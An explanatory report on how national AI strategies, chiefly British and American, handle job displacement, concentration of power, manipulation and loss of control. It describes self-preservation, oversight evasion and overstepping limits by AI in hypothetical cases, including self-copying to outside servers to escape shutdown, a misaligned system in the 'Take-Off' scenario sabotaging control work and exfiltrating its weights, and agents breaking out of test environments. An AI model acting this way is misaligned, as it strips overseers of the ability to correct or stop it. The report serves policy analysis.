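# The risks of advanced AI in national strategies: job displacement, concentration of power, manipulation and loss of human control

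## What national AI strategies are and how to read their lists of risks

A national AI strategy is an official document that sets out what a government expects of artificial intelligence and what it intends to do about it. Most scholars regard Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland published theirs the same year. According to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), 95 countries had a strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 were drafting one.

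Early national AI strategies dealt mainly with research funding, skills and industrial competition, and most of the text in newer ones still does. Many governments also list risks. Four of these risks grow as AI becomes more powerful: AI may take over people's work, a few people or organizations may come to control it, it may manipulate what people believe, and people may lose control of it.

A government can easily name a danger, but whether anyone then has to act on it depends a good deal on the kind of document it appears in.

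### The documents and their force

Faveri and Bhasin count a text as a national AI strategy only if it deals strictly with AI and covers the whole country. This definition includes "action plans" and "policy frameworks" but excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector or the armed forces. It gives a clearly defined sample but leaves out many of the documents in which governments write about risk. Only 15 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin analysed have national security as a goal, and they suggest that governments may put such matters into separate security strategies. More broadly, a strategy document is any official text in which a government states what it expects of AI and what it will do.

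| Document | Usual author | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | A ministry, cabinet office or head of government | A political commitment, which a later government can drop | Norway's strategy of 2020 |
| Scenario report | A government science office or foresight unit | None: it describes possible futures so that officials can test their plans | The British government's AI scenarios for 2030 |
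| Standards framework | A technical agency or standards body | Voluntary, unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it | Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard |
| Voluntary accord | Several governments, or a government and companies | Reputation only | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Executive order or memorandum | A president or a central budget office | Binds mainly government agencies; a successor can revoke it | The US executive order on AI of 2023 |
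| Law | A legislature | Binds companies and citizens; regulators and courts enforce it | The EU's AI Act of 2024 |

The World Bank similarly sorts AI governance by force, into industry self-governance, soft law (norms that no court enforces), regulatory sandboxes (trials in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision) and hard law. Real documents do not always fit these categories. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) describes how the Biden administration put hundreds of action items into an executive order when Congress could not agree on legislation. The order served some of the purposes of a law without a vote. Russia's 2019 strategy, by contrast, was issued as a presidential decree, but its main text consists of qualitative goals for 2024 and 2030. A document's title or signature is therefore a poor guide to what it obliges anyone to do. An analysis published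 by the OECD describes most national plans as broad and declaratory.

### AGI and the four risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, rather than just one. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), defines it similarly, as general cognitive capabilities "comparable to or beyond human intelligence". Governments have not settled on a definition, and many avoid the term. Some write of "strong" AI, and others of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, whether or not they match people.

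*Job displacement* is the loss of work because AI does a task instead of a person. Suppose an insurer employs 200 people to assess claims, then buys a system to do the work and keeps 20 people to check the results. It has displaced 180 jobs, even if other firms later hire the people who held them. Governments worry about more than the number of jobs lost. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues that the high-tech sector has created immense wealth for owners of capital but not enough jobs or decent incomes for many working people, and that the resulting inequality worsens political conflict.

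*Concentration of power* means that control over AI, and over what AI brings, gathers in a few firms, states or people. One measure is investment. The World Economic Forum (2026) estimates that the United States and China take about 65% of global investment in the AI value chain. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, describes a smaller case, in which a public service buys AI to save money, turns by default to an established technology company and becomes more dependent on it.

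It can be hard to establish who controls what in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Switzerland to nine positions in the chain through firms headquartered there, but to only one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link proves that the government controls anything.

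*Manipulation* is the use of AI to change what people believe or do by bypassing or distorting their judgement. An example is a chatbot built to detect which users are lonely or frightened and to work on that feeling until they change their vote or renew a subscription. A chatbot that sets out the case for a tax and invites objections is persuading people instead. Official texts do not always distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which matters when a legislature tries to prohibit manipulation.

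*Loss of control* describes AI systems acting outside human direction, with people unable to correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) might copy itself to an outside server when its operators try to shut it down, and keep running where they cannot reach it. One possible cause is misalignment, a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intended. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs AI towards harm, because the danger comes from the system itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the two separately because keeping criminals away from a model does not prevent the model from escaping its owner.

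Writers use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it means AI disempowering humanity, probably ending in extinction, and the paper treats this as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. The 2026 review of the evidence rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak. The general definition would also cover much smaller events, such as a single runaway agent whose damage takes a company a week to repair.

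A societal harm damages work, politics, trust or equality but need not threaten humanity's survival. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods, also counts a collapse of civilisation from which people could not recover as an existential risk.

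Existential harm differs from societal harm mainly in that it is permanent. Mass unemployment could ruin millions of lives and still leave a society able to change course. The four risks do not divide neatly between the two categories. Concentration of power is a societal harm when one company can dictate prices to hospitals, but it would become existential if a small group gained permanent control over everyone else. People also disagree about whether attention to one category takes attention from the other.

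### Five questions for any official text

It helps to ask a fixed set of questions about every passage on risk, because the same word can mean a nuisance or a catastrophe, and the same sentence can appear in a law or a brochure.

1. Do the drafters name the risk? "Challenges for the labour market" could mean redundancies or a shortage of engineers.
2. Do they describe a mechanism, that is, how the harm would come about?
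3. Do they state its scale: how many people, how badly, how soon, how likely?
4. Do they make an office responsible?
5. Does a binding duty or a trigger for action follow? A trigger is an observable event that obliges somebody to act, such as a test result at which a developer must hold back a model.

The fourth question can distinguish governments that otherwise sound alike. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, according to the 2026 evidence review, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. South Korean officials worried about AI agents escaping human control therefore have an institution to refer the problem to, regardless of what either country's strategy includes on the subject.

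Russia's *AI Ethics Code* (2023) dates from 2021, and Koundouri and colleagues include it among the country's official AI documents. It contains a short line to practise on: "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems." Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves its own design, the improved version improves it again, and so on.

The line describes a process without stating the harm, which is presumably that such a system would escape its developers' control. This is one of the gravest scenarios in the field, and the line is more specific than most official texts about how people might lose control. It does not indicate the scale of the harm. An AI Ethics Commission, founded in 2022, monitors how signatories carry out the code. But the code states that compliance is voluntary, so a company that never signed has no duty under it, and the line sets no threshold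 at which a developer would have to stop.

### What happens between goal and instrument

Researchers have asked versions of the last two questions about many strategies at once. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, searched national strategies from the OECD's policy database for twelve kinds of objective, eight methods of foresight and ten kinds of policy instrument, such as research funding or regulation. Two researchers coded each document independently. They then scored each pairing, such as an objective with an instrument, from 0 to 3: 0 if either was missing, 1 if both merely appeared, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if it stated the connection explicitly.

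Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95% of the strategies, and ethical or responsible AI in 85%. Governments explicitly tied competitiveness to research funding in 85% of the strategies, while ethical goals were the most common case of misalignment. These goals often had no matching policy instrument, or one that lacked operational detail. In 30% of the strategies, governments included both a workforce objective and a skills programme but never connected them. This gap matters for job displacement because retraining is the first remedy governments turn to.

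These percentages are approximate. The paper puts its sample at "15-20" strategies, although its table lists twenty, and some of its figures (such as 68% for links between ethics and regulation) do not match any whole number out of twenty. The newest document in the table dates from September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the study offers little evidence of how governments responded to the systems that made AGI a political subject.

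However, the broad pattern also appears in the 74 strategies, dated up to 2025, that Faveri and Bhasin studied. Ethical use of AI is a principle in 68 of them, while human rights are a goal in 23 and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments may erode public trust if they adopt ethical language without acting on it.

A strategy can also be coherent while covering few topics. Azin and Zandhessami place Canada among their four most coherent cases, with Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* sorted 34 countries on six attributes and rated Canada low on all six and the United States high on all six. Both results can be right, because the Brookings method checks which topics a plan covers. Canada's 2017 strategy covered few, but it matched its few goals closely to its means. A government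 can get a high mark for coherence by promising little, and neither score shows whether anyone is responsible for a particular risk.

### Which document stands for a country

Comparing countries means choosing a text to represent each one. *How countries write their AI futures*, published by Antoine and Chalmers in May 2026, shows how much the results depend on that choice. They took the most recent flagship strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a policy database they founded, and scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the texts by meaning rather than by particular keywords. They built two measures from the themes, one for the balance between ethics-and-regulation language and growth-and-innovation language and one for the weight of practical delivery, and used an algorithm to group the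 countries by their full profiles.

The countries fall into four clusters, which do not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese camps. The United States shares a growth-oriented cluster with Britain, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Denmark and Italy. France and Germany are with Saudi Arabia and South Korea in a cluster with more weight on ethics and regulation. China's cluster includes India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore.

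The American result is based on one document, the Action Plan of 2025. If Antoine and Chalmers had used the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a thinner and more targeted text, the United States would have appeared elsewhere on the map. They regard this as part of their finding, since governments write policy texts for particular purposes at particular moments. Any claim about "the American approach to AI risk" therefore needs to specify a document and a date.

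The choice of documents did much to determine the findings of the Athens working paper. Koundouri and colleagues examined official texts from eleven countries (Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU and several international organisations. They measured ten keywords as a share of all the words in each country's documents. "Risk" was the most prominent, at 0.885% of the words in both the Australian texts and the EU's AI Act, 0.742% in the British texts and 0.516% in the American ones, compared with 0.046% in the Chinese ones. In South Africa's documents, "ethic" stood out, at 0.528%. Most important here, the paper reports that AGI, which was not one of the ten keywords, does not appear in any of the official documents.

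The keyword shares are weak evidence of how much a government worries. "High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's AI Act, and drafters have to repeat it whenever they impose a duty on such systems, so the count partly measures legal vocabulary. The other nine keywords are trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. None of them corresponds to job displacement, concentration of power, manipulation or loss of control, so a government could devote a chapter to any of these four risks without changing the shares much.

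The claim about AGI needs to be checked against the paper's appendix, which lists the documents. Eight of the countries in the appendix also appear in Azin and Zandhessami's sample. The two lists share a document for Canada, India and Norway, but none for the other five.

| Country | Koundouri and colleagues | Azin and Zandhessami |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Proposals for guardrails; *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* | AI Action Plan (2021) |
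| China | Rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and weather services | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| Japan | Interim report of the AI Strategy Council and a bill to promote AI (both 2025) | AI Strategy 2019 |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan and a bill in the House of Lords (both 2025) | AI Sector Deal (2018); National AI Strategy (2021) |
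| United States | Two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI (2025) | American AI Initiative; National AI R&D Strategic Plan (both 2019) |

The American memoranda are instructions to civil servants on procurement and on managing their agencies' software, so their drafters had no particular reason to discuss machines that equal human beings. The same is true of China's rules, which govern how companies operate online services. For Britain, the Athens team used an economic growth plan and a bill that had only had its first reading. It left out the National AI Strategy of 2021, which would have changed the finding because it includes a sentence on the long-term risk of AGI.

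It fails even on the list as it stands. The appendix includes Russia's 2019 strategy. The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), contains the words "artificial general intelligence, aka strong artificial intelligence". The appendix also includes the February 2024 decree that amended the strategy. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal bulletin on that decree, lists "strong artificial intelligence" among the terms the decree newly defines.

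Koundouri and colleagues left Russia out of their keyword table, though they discuss it elsewhere in the paper, and a search for "AGI" may well have missed a different term used by Russian officials. They acknowledge that AGI has no consistent operational definition, which makes it hard to judge whether policies address it. Their result describes, at most, the laws and administrative rules in the sample. It does not support the wider conclusion the abstract suggests, that national AI policy had not addressed AGI by the spring of 2025.

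## The United Kingdom: from one sentence on AGI to five scenarios

The sentence on AGI that Koundouri and colleagues passed over is in the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for Artificial Intelligence published in September 2021. It says that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. "Non-aligned" means misaligned, so the sentence is about loss of control, but the strategy does not explain how people would lose it. It moves directly to dangers that needed attention "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

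Two of the ten actions at the end of the chapter address the long term. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks, partly by evaluating how much technical expertise the government had. The government would also work with national security and defence officials and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Neither action required any AI developer to change its plans.

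### The summit papers of 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and in November 2023 the UK government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. To inform the talks, it produced a much longer account of the dangers, the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. DSIT, the science and technology department, published the paper with a note that it "does not represent government policy".

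The paper described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In the first, organisations lose control unintentionally by handing over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective than their staff. Eventually so much depends on these systems that taking the decisions back is difficult and risky. In the second, AI systems act to increase their own influence. A system would have to be disposed to do this and able to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from an unintended goal, since more influence helps with many different goals. The ability could consist of manipulating people, breaking into computer systems or spreading copies of itself online.

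The paper described early signs of such abilities in the systems of 2023. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, they agreed with that side considerably more often. The paper nevertheless called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

Manipulation comes up in three parts of the paper. Chatbots may promote skewed or radical views by agreeing with their users, without anyone having planned it. Propagandists may use AI to write a different false message for each voter. And an AI system may manipulate people to gain influence for itself. Because manipulation can be a societal harm, a form of misuse and a step towards loss of control, it is hard to assign to a single office.

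The drafters were more cautious about jobs. They considered IT, finance and law the most exposed sectors, and thought that new roles might roughly offset the losses, as they had before 1980. The UK government also covered market power in AI under a separate heading. Neither subject was central to the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* listed misuse and loss of control as the two main topics, but said this was not meant to minimise wider societal risks.

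An annex to the discussion paper, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), instead describes five possible versions of the world in 2030. The annex dates from January 2024, but the office, which is headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, published it only in April 2025. The office also commissioned a small, quick study of what the public thought of the scenarios. Participants ranked safety above capability and held the government responsible for safeguarding jobs.

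### Opportunities and security in 2025

A new government shifted the emphasis in early 2025. In January it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. The previous government had launched the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

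eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. On loss of control, Kyle had a point. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that future risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and that Britain could not afford to ignore them.

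The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after their release. Its researchers study whether AI systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them, and how to oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned. They also study how people could use AI to influence others' views and reduce their autonomy. The institute's mandate clearly includes loss of control and manipulation. Job displacement and concentration of power are at most part of what the institute calls "societal resilience", which covers risks that emerge as widely used AI interacts with economic and social structures.

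### Six uncertainties and a five-point scale

The fullest British treatment of all four risks is *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and DSIT and published on 15 June 2026. It replaces the earlier scenarios. The office now advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before anyone builds AGI. The report's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, which AI reaches by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. The evidence annex cites a stricter definition, the ability to perform any cognitive task a human can, which AI approaches only in the most extreme scenario.

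The scenarios are built from six "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly influence the future of AI but that nobody can yet predict. Each has a scale from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | What 1 means in 2030 | What 5 means in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
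| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and the public has limited access | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades human control; malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; harms are rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI is part of most work and daily life and has wide autonomy |
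| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers, and many new roles appear | AI mainly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry continues, but nations agree on shared standards |

The ends of each scale mark the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI far more capable than the systems of mid-2026, and a score of 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. High scores are good on some scales and bad on others, so their sum would be meaningless.

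The security scale also combines whether AI stays under human control with how much harm people do with it, although the two can vary separately. Two scenarios score 4 for different reasons. In one, AI mostly does what its operators want, but criminals and hostile states get a good deal of help from it. In the other, AI still surprises its operators, but defences generally keep up with attacks.

For the original set, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties. Taking the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The office checked each outcome against every other and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a full narrative for each.

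For 2026, the Government Office for Science kept this framework but changed some parts. It separated labour displacement from adoption so that officials would not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. It moved constraints such as computing power and data under capability, and renamed "safety" as "security". It also rewrote the evidence and all the narratives, using workshops and peer review. Six uncertainties would allow 64 combinations of extremes, but the office again chose five scenarios.

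### The five scenarios and their scores

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Closest scenario in the 2023 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
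| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but downloadable models nearly catch up with the best private ones, and both businesses and attackers use them heavily. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks, but it mainly helps workers in the first and mainly replaces them in the second. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system is misaligned.

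These scores come from the headings of the narratives. Each scenario also has a radar chart, and some of the charts' written descriptions give different scores. For Slow Burn, the description puts security at around 5 instead of 4, and displacement just above 0, which is outside the scale. For Augmented Growth, it puts cooperation at around 4 instead of 5, and for Open Frontier the differences are about half a point. An official who relied on the chart descriptions would consider Slow Burn as secure as Augmented Growth. In the annex on changes since 2023, the office reports raising Slow Burn's access score from 1 to 2, but the heading gives 3.

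The most important change from the earlier scenarios concerns loss of control. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one system might have become too general for anyone to evaluate across all its uses, yet the scenario scored 4 out of 5 for safety. Another scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, covered misuse and accidents involving highly capable open models. In 2026 the office merged the two into Take-Off, lowered the safety score to 1 and made a misaligned system central to the scenario.

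The office deliberately left any largely favourable future out of the first set, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require policy. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. Comparing individual scores requires some care, because the office also updated the scales. Open Frontier, for example, scores 1 for capability where its predecessor scored 3, because the office now wanted it to represent a slowdown in progress.

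### Where the four risks appear

*Job displacement* occurs in every scenario, but its scale varies. In Slow Burn it affects mainly junior and routine roles. In Transformation Economy unemployment reaches recession levels, and in Take-Off it is even higher. In the last two scenarios, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and many of them have to accept lower pay and less secure work.

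Economic growth differs between the two scenarios. In Transformation Economy, unemployed people spend less and profits flow to American AI companies, so British growth falls. In Take-Off, investment and spending by the wealthy keep growth high even though millions are out of work. A government that tracked only growth could therefore miss the unemployment in Take-Off.

*Concentration of power* is commercial in Transformation Economy, where two American companies hold nearly the whole market and Britain depends on them for productivity and defence while its income tax revenue declines. In Take-Off it is political, with the leading American companies in a partnership with the US government, which gets the best systems first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access months later, and the public waits months longer.

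Wider access does not necessarily prevent concentration of power. The Open Frontier scenario has the top score for distribution, but Chinese systems become the default in most of the world, which gives China influence over every country that builds on them. The Government Office for Science treats concentration mainly as a matter of firms and states, and its scenarios include little about a small group using AI to seize power within a country.

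*Manipulation* has no scale of its own, so it is easy to overlook. The clearest case is in Slow Burn, otherwise the mildest scenario, where hostile states deploy large numbers of AI agents before elections to hold persuasive conversations with voters, and trust in democratic processes declines. The scenario still scores 4 for security. In Take-Off, people talk to AI for hours a day and depend heavily on its advice. The office warns that a misaligned system might later try to persuade powerful people to help it. Manipulation plays little part in Transformation Economy.

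*Loss of control* follows the two routes from the 2023 discussion paper. In Transformation Economy, it is gradual and requires no deception. AI systems mostly do what their operators want, and people keep the final say on strategic decisions but overrule the AI less and less. The office expects people to become increasingly disempowered in this way even if the systems remain secure.

In Take-Off, training gives the system goals that lead it to resist human control, and nobody notices. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss safety concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure and other important systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix appears to work, and nobody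 can verify the system's internal reasoning any more. Human managers still sign off on decisions, mostly by approving recommendations they struggle to understand. By 2040, in the most extreme case, the system could threaten humanity's existence.

Control can become a problem even when AI has not surpassed human experts. In Open Frontier, the scenario with the lowest capability score, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources, coordinate large numbers of copies and evade shutdown. The damage includes service outages. Open Frontier differs from Take-Off in how much harm escaped systems can do and whether people can see it happening.

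### What the scenarios leave open

The Government Office for Science states at the top of the report that it "is not a statement of policy". The report gives no probabilities, so readers cannot infer that officials expect Take-Off or consider it a one-in-five chance. The real future may combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another, so it would be misleading to think of a single scenario as "correct".

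The office also assumes that the British government does nothing new. This helps with testing policies, because a scenario that already included a retraining programme could not show what happens without one. The harms in the scenarios are therefore not forecasts. The office concludes that, "without government intervention", AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms".

The assumption is hard to maintain. In Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, and Britain could hardly join such an agreement without some policy of its own. The scenario therefore seems to depend on government action that the method is supposed to exclude.

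Some economic assumptions matter just as much. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that laws, habits and limited access could prevent this and keep more people in work. In the high-adoption scenarios, it also assumes that Britain keeps its access to foreign models.

### Testing a retraining scheme

The report explains how to stress test a policy. For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder their plan, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. They then look for actions that make sense in several scenarios. The health department did this with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed that advanced AI would arrive and wanted to know how well the health and care system would cope.

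The same three scenarios work well for an invented example. Suppose the government offers a six-month course in supervising AI agents to 10,000 office workers who have lost their jobs, and funds it with a payroll levy.

The scheme does well in Augmented Growth. Workers direct teams of AI agents, new jobs appear in AI integration and oversight, and rising wages increase revenue from the levy. But many workers in this scenario lose their own skills and struggle when an AI system fails, so the course would also need to have trainees practise doing the work without AI.

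The scheme does much worse in Transformation Economy. If trainees do no better than displaced workers in general, 5,000 of the 10,000 find jobs. Few of them will supervise AI agents, because the new roles mostly require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Redundancies come suddenly from 2029, so applications rise just as payrolls and the levy shrink. If the main problem is a shortage of jobs, better training will affect who gets a vacancy more than how many vacancies there are.

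The employment figures are the same in Take-Off, but the country is richer. The money goes largely to the owners of capital, and a payroll levy does not tax it. Trainees learn on public systems about six months behind the best ones. Those who do become supervisors mostly approve decisions they cannot properly judge, so the scheme may even give the false impression that people are in charge. No change to the curriculum would fix the misaligned system.

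Training for construction or hospitality is worth adding, since all three scenarios include such work, although wages for it are low in Transformation Economy. A tax base wider than payrolls would be safer. In two of the scenarios, half of the trainees may need income support, and the government should plan for that before 2029. It could also track entry-level hiring and the share of trainees in work after six months, and move places between courses when these figures fall.

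Officials cannot use the exercise to work out how many places to fund on each course, because that depends on how likely each scenario is. Decisions about retraining fall to skills programmes and the government's Future of Work Unit.

### What the government has committed itself to

Ministers' commitments are much narrower than the scenarios. The firmest is the AI Security Institute, which has a budget, staff and a testing programme. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented further plans in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that they include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The plans therefore touch on emergency planning. Four days before the speech, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier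 AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Members of Parliament have been more specific about what is missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no controls on how companies use AI internally, and no power to stop dangerous activity. The institute has no legal right to the unreleased models it tests, so it depends on companies to provide them. The committee also pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

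Ministers do not intend to close all of these gaps by law. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it passed such a law.

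This is close to Transformation Economy, where countries outside the leading group rely on foreign AI and so have less freedom to choose their own policies. The scenario supports Reynolds's point that Britain has little leverage. But it also shows that waiting makes it riskier to pass a law that could jeopardise access to foreign models. Britain will depend more on those models as businesses and public services adopt more AI, so it would have more to lose in 2030 than in 2026.

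## The United States: federal documents from 2023 to 2026

The US federal government adopted an ambitious policy on AI risk in 2023, abandoned it in 2025 and took up parts of it again in 2026. Five documents, none of which is a law, mark these changes. One came from President Joe Biden and four from President Donald Trump's second administration. Biden's order of 2023 and Trump's of June 2026 mainly instruct federal agencies, the Action Plan of 2025 is a national strategy, the recommendations of March 2026 are requests to Congress, and the Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with six companies.

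### Biden's order and its definition of a dangerous model

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. At the start of the order, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers; stifle competition; and pose risks to national security". He also mentioned fraud, bias and disinformation.

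Biden's principles therefore mention job displacement explicitly. They treat concentration of power as a market problem, since dominant firms might use their chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. To counter manipulation, Biden promised labels that would let Americans tell when AI had generated something. Labels help against fake videos, but they do little to protect a lonely user from being manipulated by a chatbot that the user already knows is a chatbot.

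The order includes loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the focus of much of its safety work. The term covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

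A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things. The definition depended on the model's underlying ability, so adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt it.

The third example is close to the usual meaning of loss of control, and it includes a mechanism, deception. But the definition lists it as one more ability that endangers security, alongside designing a nerve agent, and does not indicate how much damage an uncontrolled system might do.

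The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines, including some for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

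Six months later the administration published its own strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprints with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan dismisses Biden's order as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime".

The plan calls for "rapid retraining for individuals impacted by AI-related job displacement" and a research hub at the Labor Department to study how AI affects employment.

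The plan addresses manipulation selectively. In it, the administration treated foreign influence through AI as a risk, but held that the government should largely stay out of misinformation at home. It wanted to help courts detect deepfakes, because fake evidence could deny people justice, and it wanted officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But it also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, and presented this as a protection of free speech.

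The plan aims to concentrate international power in the United States. Within the American market, the administration saw some disadvantages in relying on a few suppliers. It supported open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. But it never called the power of the largest companies a danger, and it ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

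On loss of control, the plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It therefore proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It argues that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Safety researchers make a similar diagnosis, but the plan's concern is whether the armed forces can rely on AI, rather than whether people can stop it.

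However, the Action Plan also says that when the Defense Department successfully automates a workflow, it should "permanently transition that workflow to the AI-based implementation as quickly as practicable". This resembles the gradual route to loss of control described in the British discussion paper of 2023, but the Action Plan treats it only as a matter of efficiency.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the plan left serious gaps, including in interpretability and model behaviour. Its paper *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) suggested that such risks might need more federal involvement. This criticism is a little unfair, since the plan gives interpretability its own section and research programme. It does apply to obligations, though, because no company has to understand a model before selling it.

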